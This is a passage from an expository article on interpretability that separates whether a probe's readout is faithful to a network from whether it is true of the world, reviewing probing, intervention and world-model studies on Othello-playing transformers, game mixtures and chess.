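# Separating faithfulness from truth in interpretability using board games, modular arithmetic and simulated physics

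## Two comparisons: readout with network, and network with world

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain neural networks' behaviour from what happens inside them. It usually produces *readouts*, which are statements about a network's internals, for instance that a layer of a language model encodes the part of speech of each word, or that a network trained on game records encodes the state of the board. A readout can fail by misdescribing the network, or by correctly describing a network whose representation of the world is wrong.

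With most real data, it is hard to check whether a network's internal state matches the world, because nobody has a complete record of the facts behind, for example, a million film reviews. In board games, modular arithmetic and simulated physics, people wrote the rules or the simulator, so researchers know exactly what state or rule produced the data (the *ground truth*). They can therefore check separately whether a readout matches the network and whether the network matches the world.

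### Activations, probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. The numbers each layer passes on are its *activations*. For one input at one layer, they form a vector, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long.

A *probe* is a small classifier or regressor trained on these vectors to predict a chosen quantity while the network stays fixed. A linear probe uses only weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe adds one or more hidden layers. A high score means that the quantity can be decoded from the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses that this does not mean the network depends on the quantity, because the information may be left over from earlier processing and later layers may never use it.

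An *intervention* changes activations in the middle of a computation to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Researchers may erase information, overwrite it, or copy it in from a run on a different input.

With a *sparse autoencoder*, nobody chooses the quantity in advance. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. The sparse kind incurs a penalty when many of its internal units are active at once, so it has to rebuild each activation vector from a few features in a large set. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that this training rewards only accurate rebuilding. The features get their meaning afterwards, when a person or another model labels each one by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. The label is also a readout and can fail in the same two ways.

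### Faithful and true

The settled use of "faithful" in this literature owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They distinguish faithfulness (how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's reasoning process) from plausibility (how convincing people find it). One case that worries them is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend together with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it. They also hold that a test of faithfulness should not rely on correct answers supplied by people, because an interpretation has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They expect no method to be faithful on every input, so they call for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree.

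A readout is *faithful* if it matches what the network represents and uses, whether or not the network is right. A network's representation, or a readout, is *true* if it matches the state of the world or the rule that governs it. Researchers who already know the right answer can easily confuse the two, because a readout that gives that answer will look convincing.

### One square, three values

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves, without showing it a board, and had it predict legal next moves.

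The square D5 holds a white disc at the start. Black opens at C5 and traps that disc against a black one on E5, so D5 turns black. Let W be the true content of the square (empty, black or white), N the value the network uses to compute the next move, and R the value the readout gives. After Black's move, W is black.

N is not directly visible, but it affects the probabilities the network gives to moves. White moves next, and with D5 black the legal moves are C4, C6 and E6. If D5 were white, C6 would be illegal and B5, D3 and F5 would be legal. If D5 were empty, only C4 and E6 would remain. A network that gives high probability to B5, D3 and F5 is behaving as if D5 were still white.

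| Case | W | N | R | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | black | black | All three agree |
| 2 | black | white | white | A faithful report of an error |
| 3 | black | black | white | A bad readout of a right network |
| 4 | black | white | black | The readout supplies a truth that the network does not use |
| 5 | black | white | empty | All three differ |

Anyone who checks the readout only against the board will mark case 2 as a failure, even though the readout matches the network. In case 3, the same check may lead them to conclude that the network no longer represents the disc correctly, when the error is in the readout. Case 5 can occur only if the quantity has at least three possible values.

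The scheme assumes that N exists. A network might predict legal moves through a collection of shortcuts, with no internal value for D5. In that case, no readout of D5 is faithful, even if it is accurate.

Philosophers of cognitive science have long wanted any account of representation to allow for case 2. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) does so with the last of its three criteria: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. Editing the activations can test for misrepresentation. If the network has D5 wrong, moving the activations towards the true value, and changing nothing else, should improve the output. On the board above, C6 should return to the list of predicted moves.

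### What a probe's score leaves open

The usual score for a probe is the share of inputs on which R equals W. Write p₁ to p₅ for the shares of inputs that fall into the five cases. Then there are three different rates of agreement:

- probe accuracy: P(R = W) = p₁ + p₄
- agreement of readout and network: P(R = N) = p₁ + p₂
- accuracy of the network's own value: P(N = W) = p₁ + p₃

Probe accuracy counts cases 1 and 4 together, so it doesn't show how often each occurs. Suppose two networks are each tested on 1,000 positions. In the first network, all three values agree in 950 positions, and in the other 50 the network is right but the probe misreads it. In the second, all three values agree in 700 positions, the probe is right and the network wrong in 250, and the network is right but the probe misreads it in 50. Both probes are 95 per cent accurate, but the first readout agrees with its network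 in 95 per cent of positions and the second in only 70 per cent.

The accuracy of the probe and the network limits how often they can disagree. P(R = N) is at least P(R = W) + P(N = W) − 1, so if each is right 99 per cent of the time, they agree on at least 98 per cent of inputs. The inputs on which they might disagree are then few, but they include the network's errors, which are often the reason for looking inside it.

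A readout can agree perfectly with the network and still be unfaithful. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes activations with two parts, where the first contains an accurate model of the world but later layers read only the second. If the second part also happens to hold the right value, R and N match on every ordinary input, and only an intervention would reveal that the probe is reading the first part, which has no effect on the output.

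### Why true labels pull a probe towards the truth

Researchers train probes on W because they have no labels for N, and this biases the probes. Wherever N and W differ, training penalises the faithful answer and rewards the true one, so the probe will exploit any other clue to W in the activations. For D5, an obvious clue is the list of moves played so far, from which a short program can compute the whole board. If the activations preserve that list, a powerful enough probe can work out the square by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that when a representation loses no information about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task on top of it.

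A probe can score above chance by using features that are only correlated with the concept it is meant to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection (2022)* reports an experiment with text classifiers built not to use a certain concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the classifier's main task, a probe for it scored about 50 per cent, which is chance. The probe's accuracy rose with the correlation in the data, because the probe could rely on features of the main task instead.

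There is still a reasonable case for training probes on true labels. Harding treats probes as proxies because nobody can see directly how the later layers decode an activation. The best available substitute is a set of successful probes that resemble those layers in architecture and complexity. If the network is right about most positions, W matches N in most of the training data. A probe too simple to fit the exceptions may then reproduce the network's errors, as a faithful readout should. This is not guaranteed, however. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) found chess board probes that were closer to the true position than the network's own moves were.

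### Controls

One control is to train the same kind of probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Random weights still pass on some information about the input, so this probe can beat guessing. The important measure is how much better the probe does on the trained network.

Another check is to give the probe meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can learn only by memorising, and defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On a language model of the time, a linear probe for part of speech reached 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes did almost equally well on the real tags, but the second could have got much of its score by memorising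 words.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* argues that control tasks are a poor match for natural language because the ideal solution to one is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* tested the assumption that accuracy on a control task's random labels reflects the probe alone. This accuracy dropped substantially when the probed model had random weights, so it also depends on the representation.

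A third precaution is to limit the probe's capacity, most simply by keeping it linear. Barez and colleagues cite a result showing that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an arbitrary hypothesis about its workings. However, a linear probe will miss anything the network stores in a nonlinear form, so a low score from a simple probe is weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

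All three precautions help to decide whether the information comes from the trained network or from the probe, but they provide little evidence about N. A network could pass all three and never use what the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses about what the network uses, which interventions, among other methods, can confirm.

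The simplest intervention erases what a linear probe reads. If h is the activation vector and w the probe's direction, *amnesic probing* replaces h with

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which removes the component of h along w, and then measures how much the network's performance suffers. The answer can be "hardly at all". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise (2026)* recounts the case of BERT, a language model from which probes recover parts of speech with ease. Removing the information that those probes exploited had a minimal effect on the model's predictions of words. The probe predicts the label, but it would be an overstatement to say on that evidence that BERT has the concept in any strong sense.

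Erasure results can also be hard to interpret. The output may stay the same because the network keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere, or get worse because the edit destroyed something besides its target. Harding therefore requires an edit to leave probes' predictions for all other properties roughly unchanged, a condition that experiments can only approximate.

Overwriting a value is a more specific test because the hypothesis must predict what the network will do instead. If the activations encode D5 as black and an experimenter edits them until the probe reads white, the network should stop predicting C6 as a move and start predicting B5, D3 and F5. Li and colleagues made such edits in their Othello network, one square at a time, and its predictions largely matched the edited board.

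### What a domain has to supply

To make both comparisons, researchers need a domain whose generator they know. Otherwise W is itself an estimate, and a mismatch between N and W might come from an error in the labels. They must also be able to compute the state for any input, including the rare ones on which the network fails, so that they can record W, N and R for the same input.

The remaining requirement is being able to make new inputs. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, show why with an example from chest X-rays. If sick patients always lie on the table in one posture and healthy patients in another, a model that relies on posture and a model that relies on signs of disease will make identical predictions for every patient anyone can collect. A sick patient in the healthy posture would distinguish the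 two models, but no such patient turns up. In Othello, an experimenter who suspects that a network relies on a shortcut can generate games in which the shortcut and the rules give different answers.

Anyone who hopes to learn about the world from a network's internals needs both comparisons to succeed. A faithful readout of a mistaken network repeats the mistake. In a study that Oh and Jin discuss, networks detected a respiratory infection from chest X-rays, and the explanation methods correctly showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of the image. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals. A true but unfaithful readout contains nothing learned from how the network uses the data, because its truth comes from the labels used to train the probe, and no such labels exist in a field where the truth is unknown.

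Oh and Jin argue further that even a model that gives the right answer on every possible input may compute it by a different mechanism from the one in nature. A faithful account of the model would then describe the wrong mechanism. This matters most where the ground truth is a rule, as in modular arithmetic or planetary orbits, because correct answers there do not establish whether the network has learned the rule.

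### What counts as a world model

Much of the argument about these domains is over whether a network has a "world model", a term people use for several different things. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, it usually means something that represents both the state of the environment and the effects of actions on it. A purely behavioural standard ignores the network's internals. For example, Balogh and Jelasity call a model *sound* if it chooses a valid next move after every valid sequence of moves that can be continued.

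The 2025 paper by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg is about what happens inside. A lookup table could predict the next board in noughts and crosses perfectly, they observe, and it would be unhelpful to say that the table has a model of the game. Their basic definition has these parts. An observation function α turns a state of the world w into an input, the early layers f₁ turn the input into activations, and a simple function g, typically a linear probe, maps the activations to a simplified picture of the world. The activations contain a world model if

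g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

where φ is a simple function that takes the picture directly from the world. For Othello, w is the game so far, α lists the moves, φ gives the contents of the squares and g is the probe. Applied to D5, the equation says that R = W. It leaves N out.

Further conditions make the definition stricter. A world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function could extract it from the raw input. With linear probes, square occupancy fails this test because it is a linear function of the moves played, whereas disc colour generally is not. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could extract it from the output either, which excludes networks whose task is to report the state in question.

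The *causal* condition requires the network to use the world model. The world model must predict some varying aspect of the network's output, so that changing the represented state changes the output accordingly. In the strongest version, the world model determines the output completely. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think this may be attainable for a network that does modular addition, but unlikely for ChatGPT.

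They intend all these equations to hold approximately, so a network can have a world model and still rely on crude heuristics for part of its behaviour. The two imaginary networks with 95 per cent probes show how much then depends on the definition. If the probes are simple and 95 per cent is close enough, both networks have a world model in the basic sense. But in a quarter of positions, the second network acts on a wrong board while the probe shows the right one, and the causal condition fails there.

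## Othello: reading and editing the board inside a network

Othello-GPT, the network that Li and colleagues trained, is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares are filled from the start). A game is a list of up to 60 of these words, and the network has to predict each word from the ones before it. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4, that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours.

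Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million synthetic games, in which both players choose legal moves at random, and another on human championship games, of which they had about 140,000. Random play contains no strategy to learn, so the best possible prediction gives equal probability to every legal move and none to illegal moves. On new games, the top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the version trained on random play, 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

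Memorising games cannot explain this. Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that opens with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, but a network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

### Reading the board

Li and colleagues looked for the board by training probes on the activations after each of the eight layers to classify each square as black, white or empty. About half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that always predicted "empty" would be wrong about half the time. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached in any layer.

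| Probe | Network trained on random games | Network trained on championship games | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 23.6% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear (one hidden layer) | 1.7% | 9.4% | 25.4% |

The nonlinear probe's hidden layer hardly helps on the untrained network, so the probe is not computing the board itself from the traces of the moves that random weights preserve. On the network trained on random games, the probe's error falls from 11.3 per cent after the first layer to 3.4 after the fourth and 1.7 after the seventh. Li and colleagues concluded that the network computes the board state and stores it in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

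### Editing one square

To test whether the later layers use the board that the probe finds, Li and colleagues edited one square at a time. They had to edit several layers, because each layer computes the activations for the latest move partly from the activations for earlier moves, and those still encode the old board. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Give the network a partial game, run it as far as the fourth layer and take the activation vector x at the latest move.
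2. Choose a square and a new content for it. The target board B′ is the board that the probe reads from x, with that one square changed.
3. Adjust x, keeping the probe's weights fixed, until the probe reads B′. Each adjustment is a step of gradient descent, x ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x, where p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far it is from B′ and α sets the size of the step.
4. Run the next layer, adjust its output in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
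5. Take the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on B′. Count as an error each illegal move among them and each legal move missing from them.

In one game that Li and colleagues show in detail, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc, and the change lasted only after further edits.

They tried this on 1,000 positions that can arise in legal play. Scored against the edited boards, the unedited predictions had 2.68 errors on average, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. Errors come in pairs, because every illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means at least 94 per cent of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

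A second set of 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. These edits worked at least as well as the first set, with an average of 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. If they merely pushed the activations towards those of another game in the training data, they should have failed, because no game reaches these boards. The later layers therefore seem to compute the legal moves from the contents of the squares, even in combinations that did not appear in training.

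These edits deliberately give the network a wrong board, and the probe reads that wrong board correctly. This is good evidence that the readout is faithful, at least for the squares and positions tested. The evidence for its truth comes separately, from the 1.7 per cent error rate on unedited games.

Li and colleagues also used the edits to explain single predictions. They edited each square in turn and recorded how much the predicted move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with a large effect were almost always the ones that make the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect, since it predicts which legal move an expert will choose.

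### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) soon overturned the conclusion that the board has a nonlinear form in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They took the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games and changed the probes' labels from black, white and empty to "mine" (a disc of the player about to move), "yours" (a disc of the opponent) and "empty". A linear probe with the new labels reached 99.6 per cent accuracy in its best layer. With the old labels, linear probes never exceeded 75.0 per cent and nonlinear ones reached 98.7. Always choosing the most common content for each square at each point in the game gave 61.8 per cent.

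A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. If +1 also stands for black and −1 for white, the colour of the disc is

c = m · p.

If the activations encode m and p, a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the two, and no weighted sum gives their product. To output "black" when m and p are both +1 or both −1, and "white" when they differ, a probe needs at least one hidden layer. A linear probe can still identify empty squares, since they are empty whoever is to move. If it recognised all of them and guessed the colour of the remaining half, it would be right about three-quarters of the time, which is roughly what the linear colour probes achieved.

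The new labels also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction for "mine" on that square to the activations at every layer:

x′ = x + αd.

On 1,000 test positions, this edit left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 for no edit. Adding the direction for "empty" could also erase a disc, which left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method.

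Both sets of labels are true of every position, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other, but one set fits the network better. The linear colour probes scored low because of the choice of labels, but their scores looked like evidence about how the network stores the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious categories for someone looking at a board, but they are less useful for predicting moves because the rules are the same for both players.

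The successful edits fit both descriptions, because with White to move, making D5 white and making D5 "mine" are the same change. The better evidence for the relative labels is that one fixed direction per square works throughout the game, whereas a direction for "black" would have to change after every move. The network's attention heads, which carry information from earlier moves to the latest one, also fit the relative labels, since some read only the moves of the player about to move and others only the opponent's.

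Whether a representation is linear can depend on which quantity we take it to represent. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law.

### A board computed by local rules

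The probes and edits don't show how the network computes the board or whether all its predictions depend on it. For each position, Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right and the earliest at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. It also happened when they checked only the squares that make the legal moves legal. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough to predict them. The network still uses the board after move 30, since edits made at that stage left 0.112 errors on average, compared with 1.988 without them.

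Lin and colleagues examined individual neurons in 2024. According to the summary in *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), they found that when a move traps discs, a neuron in an early layer changes the represented colour of those discs. If a player has just moved at A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", but it does nothing for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. On some boards it shifts a square the wrong way, and later layers have to correct the result.

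The step from board to legal moves looks similar. Many neurons in the second half of the network each respond to patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in only three layers recognised about three-quarters of them almost perfectly. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network consists of many independent rules like these, which are unreliable individually but accurate together. They could not rule out that it also contains a more compact algorithm.

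These local rules are evidence against Othello-GPT replaying the game internally, turning discs over move by move as a person would. The architecture makes that unlikely in any case, since a game can have 60 moves and the network has eight layers to process them. But the rules do not refute the existence of the board representation. They write their results into the same directions that the mine/yours probes read, and editing those directions changes the predicted moves regardless of how the network computed the board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model also does not require the computation to be short. At the level of the processor, an ordinary move-checking program is also a long series of small local checks.

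The finding matters for unusual boards. A collection of local rules can have excellent average accuracy and still fail on a rare position that makes several of them misfire together, whereas a compact algorithm that is right about one position will usually be right about similar positions anywhere on the board. The finding also means that a square may have no single represented value. In the early layers, the value a probe reads for a square often rises and falls as different rules push it in opposite directions, so a claim about what the network represents has to specify the layer.

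### Other networks and other probes

Most of this evidence comes from one trained network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the same games: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on the full set of random games, all seven predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but when trained on only 2,000 games, their error rates ranged from about 34 to 77 per cent. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent on the full set. Models pretrained on ordinary text often did worse than those that started from random weights.

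Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes because they can exploit spurious correlations, so they compared the models with each other. They gave two models the same games and looked for a linear map from one model's final activations to the other's. For GPT-2 and Bart trained on random games, the similarity after mapping was 93.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. It was still 91.3 when the method had no information about which activations in one model corresponded to which in the other.

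Yuan and Søgaard consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It shows that quite different architectures arrive at similar representations, but models that learned the same task from the same data would also resemble each other if they shared a set of useful move statistics. Yuan and Søgaard claim to recover the layout of the board, meaning where the squares lie relative to one another. Probes with known labels are a more direct way to check whether a network represents the right disc on D5.

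The mine/yours probes treat the board as a list of 192 unrelated directions, three for each of the 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tried to describe the same information with fewer parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each possible content, and it turns the network's activations into a matrix B. The score for content c on square s is

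rₛᵀ B f_c.

The vector for "mine" is the same on every square. This probe reaches 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to about the same size with a generic method gives only 85 per cent, so the smaller probe's accuracy depends on separating squares from their contents.

The square vectors also reflect the geometry of the board, although the probe had no information about it. About 60 per cent of the vectors nearest to a square's vector belong to neighbouring squares on the board. To test whether the probe's design or the statistics of the game could produce this, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations that encode real board positions with random vectors. The row and column distances between squares explained 24 per cent of the variation in similarity between the resulting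 vectors, compared with 54 per cent for the vectors from Othello-GPT.

Edits based on the new probe brought errors close to zero, even when they changed several squares at once. This supports the new probe less than it may seem to, because Lee and colleagues tried a range of strengths for every test position, and the new probe yields nearly the same directions as the old one, so edits with either should have similar effects. They do not claim that the network represents the board in this factored form. As with black/white and mine/yours, both descriptions of the activations are accurate, but here neither the accuracy nor the edits give much reason to think that one is closer to the network's own format.

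Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on chess games and edited its representation of the contents of squares. Edits with linear probes succeeded 88 per cent of the time and edits based on sparse autoencoder features 41 per cent, judged by how much probability the network then gave to legal moves. Weak edits had little or no effect, and very strong ones made the network produce nonsense. A chess square has 13 possible contents against three in Othello, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the near-perfect edits in Othello are partly due to the game's simplicity.

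### When the network breaks the rules

When Othello-GPT predicts the next move in a game that someone else has played, its top prediction is illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by itself, drawing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities, and it made an illegal move in 115 of them. That is an average of roughly 0.2 per cent per move, which is higher because random drawing sometimes picks an improbable move.

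They also used the predicted probabilities to calculate the chance of an illegal move, which rises to 7.1 per cent late in the game. According to the appendix, this is the cumulative chance of a violation up to that point, averaged over the games that are still legal, although a caption in the paper describes it as the chance that the next move is illegal. These totals do not distinguish illegal moves caused by a wrong board from those caused by failing to apply the rules to a correct one. The championship version has deeper problems. As an example, Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues that it can treat the same board differently depending on the opening that led to it.

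Cao and colleagues then tested whether rule violations could be detected from the activations. They divided illegal moves into those on an occupied square, those on an empty square that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the opponent. They created examples of each by taking recorded games and replacing one move with an illegal one. Linear probes on the activations at that move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was lower, at 78 per cent, for distinguishing all four classes (legal moves and the three kinds of violation), and moves on occupied squares were the hardest to identify.

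They also built a detector that needs no labels for illegal moves. If zₜ is the activation vector after move t, the distance the activations travel in one move is

dₜ = ‖zₜ − zₜ₋₁‖.

The detector compares this distance with its usual value at the same point in legal games. Steps tend to be unusually short after an illegal move, so the detector compares the four steps starting with that move with the four before it, and gives a high score if the later ones are shorter. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scores the illegal move higher 68 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. The figure is 76 per cent for moves that trap nothing and 60 per cent for moves on occupied squares. Measuring the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder raises the overall figure to 75 per cent.

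Such a detector would be useful where nobody knows the rules, but this one is far from reliable. At the threshold that Cao and colleagues chose, it raises a false alarm on 37 per cent of legal moves. It also needs the three moves after the suspect one, so it cannot warn in time to prevent anything. And because the researchers inserted the illegal moves themselves, the test measures how the network reacts to an illegal move in its input. It does not show whether the network's activations look the same when it is about to make its own mistake.

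### When the same moves lead to different boards

In all these experiments, a list of moves determines the board. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, removed that guarantee by training networks on more than one game. They define a game by its starting board, a rule for which moves are legal and a rule for how a move changes the board. Alongside classic Othello they used three variants:

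- **NoMidFlip** has the same starting board and the same test for legal moves, but a move turns over only the two outermost discs in a trapped line.
- **DelFlank** starts from a more spread-out position and allows a move next to any disc of the player's own colour. Trapped discs disappear from the board.
- **Iago** has the rules of classic Othello but scrambles the words for the squares, so that the word for one square in the classic game stands for another in Iago.

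The networks have the same size and design as Othello-GPT. Some learned from 20 million games of one kind, and others from 40 million games split evenly between two kinds. All of them predicted moves almost as well as possible, scoring at least 0.98 on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the best achievable prediction. Learning two kinds of game lowered the score by only about half a percentage point.

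#### Shared boards

A network that plays two games could keep a separate board for each or use one representation for both. To find out which, Chawla and colleagues trained a mine/yours/empty probe for each game on the same mixed network. They then used the classic probe's directions to edit the board while the network was processing the other game. These edits worked nearly as well as edits made with the probe trained on that game.

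The probes for classic Othello and NoMidFlip point in almost the same directions in the early and late layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones). The similarity between the classic Othello and DelFlank probes is only about 0.67, but the swapped edits still work. Two probes can therefore point in rather different directions and still act on the same part of the computation.

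The similarity between the Iago probes and the classic ones is about 0.03, no better than chance, but a single rotation of the whole space raises it to 0.98. Since a rotation has a lot of freedom, Chawla and colleagues checked how well it can align random probes, and found a similarity of 0.68. They then ran classic games through the network and rotated the activations partway through the network. At every layer except the last, the network went on to predict the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly. It had learned the same structure for both games, although the same words stand for different squares in each.

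#### Ambiguous lists

Suppose Black traps three white discs in a line. In classic Othello all three turn black, while in NoMidFlip the middle one stays white. The moves up to that point may be legal in both games, so they don't determine the middle disc's color without knowing which game is being played. A probe trained on classic boards and one trained on NoMidFlip boards should predict different colors for that square, each correct for its own game.

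The two boards also allow different next moves. If s is the list so far, the best possible prediction for a move x combines both games:

P(x | s) = P(g₁ | s) · [x legal in g₁] / n₁ + P(g₂ | s) · [x legal in g₂] / n₂,

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of legal moves in the two games. Suppose both games are equally likely, with ten legal moves in one and eight in the other. A move that is legal in both should get a probability of 11.25 per cent, a move legal only in the first 5 per cent, and a move legal only in the second 6.25 per cent. To get this right, a network needs information about both boards and about the probability of each game.

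Chawla and colleagues found that the network represents the two boards similarly where they agree and differently where they tend to differ. For each square, they calculated how often the games disagree about its content after an ambiguous list. In the last layer, this frequency explained 95 per cent of the variation across squares in how much the two games' probes differ. Probes for "empty" were almost identical, as expected, because a filled square never becomes empty again in either game.

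The network's estimate of which game it is processing becomes readable at the fifth layer. From there on, a probe for the probability of each game is about 90 per cent accurate, while in the first four layers it does no better than a simple classifier that sees only the moves. Most of the information comes from the fourth layer, whose output distinguishes the games mainly on squares where their boards differ. One attention head in the fifth layer then passes this information on.

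To test this, Chawla and colleagues took lists that were still ambiguous and pushed the activations in these components towards one game or the other. They measured how the network split its probability between moves legal only in the classic game and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. The classic moves' share was 48 per cent before the edit. Pushing towards the classic game raised it to 68 per cent, and pushing towards NoMidFlip reduced it to 1 per cent. The same kind of edit to the next most important head in the fifth layer had no effect.

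In a related experiment, pushing the network towards NoMidFlip at the fifth layer made it favour NoMidFlip moves but hardly changed what the NoMidFlip board probe read in later layers. An accurate and faithful readout of the board may therefore not be enough to predict what the network will do, because the rules it applies can change while the board stays the same.

Ordinary accuracy figures would barely reveal these components. When Chawla and colleagues disabled them, the network still put 96.4 per cent of its probability on valid moves, down from 99.9. But the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.15 per cent. The components matter mainly in the minority of positions where the two games conflict. All these results come from networks of one size trained on two games in equal proportion, and larger or more uneven mixtures may behave differently.

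#### When one game is far more likely

Some lists of moves are also legal in both classic Othello and DelFlank, but very few DelFlank games remain legal in classic Othello for long. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, Chawla and colleagues expect about 19,500 to still be legal in classic Othello after five moves, 19 after ten, and at most one after twelve. A longer list that is legal in both games therefore almost certainly comes from classic Othello.

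On such lists, the fifth-layer probe for the classic board is about 99 per cent accurate, but the one for the DelFlank board falls to about 67 per cent, so the network no longer maintains both boards. Pushing the fifth layer towards DelFlank has essentially no effect. Pushing the second layer makes the network predict DelFlank moves and raises the DelFlank probe's accuracy to 77 per cent, so the choice between the games must happen much earlier than with NoMidFlip.

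For nearly all of these lists, the classic board is the true one. In the rare case where the players are playing DelFlank, the network represents the wrong board, and a faithful readout would report it. Better training on the same mixture of games would not remove the error, because the moves make the classic game more likely.

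## Chess: accurate board readouts that the network may not use

A list of chess moves determines the position, as in Othello, but the position is harder to track. A square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, each kind moves differently, and no move may leave the player's king under attack. Chess also has billions of recorded human games, so researchers can train networks on purposeful play, whereas most of the evidence from Othello comes from random games.

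### Asking a network where the pieces are

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, tested how well a network tracks the board without using probes. They trained a small transformer on up to 200,000 games in UCI notation, which gives only the starting square and destination of each move. For example, f1b5 moves the piece on f1 to b5. To test the network's tracking of f1, they gave it a partial game followed by the token f1 and looked at the most probable next token. In their example, f1 holds a bishop that can reach e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A prediction of g1 would suggest an error about the type of piece, since bishops move only diagonally, and a prediction of g2 would suggest an error about the pawn on that square.

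They tested this on 1,000 positions, each more than 50 moves into a game. Given the square of the piece the player moved next, the network predicted a legal destination 97.7 per cent of the time, compared with 91.9 per cent for other movable pieces. With only 15,000 training games, the figures fell to 74.0 and 65.5 per cent. In another version, they added a letter for the kind of piece to a random 15 per cent of the training moves, so that they could prompt the network with N to get the square of a knight. This network gave the square of a suitable piece at least 99.6 per cent of the time.

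A readout of this kind is the network's own output, so it can't contain information about the board that the network doesn't use. But it mixes knowledge of the board with knowledge of the rules and of how people play, so a low probability for a legal move may only mean that good players avoid it.

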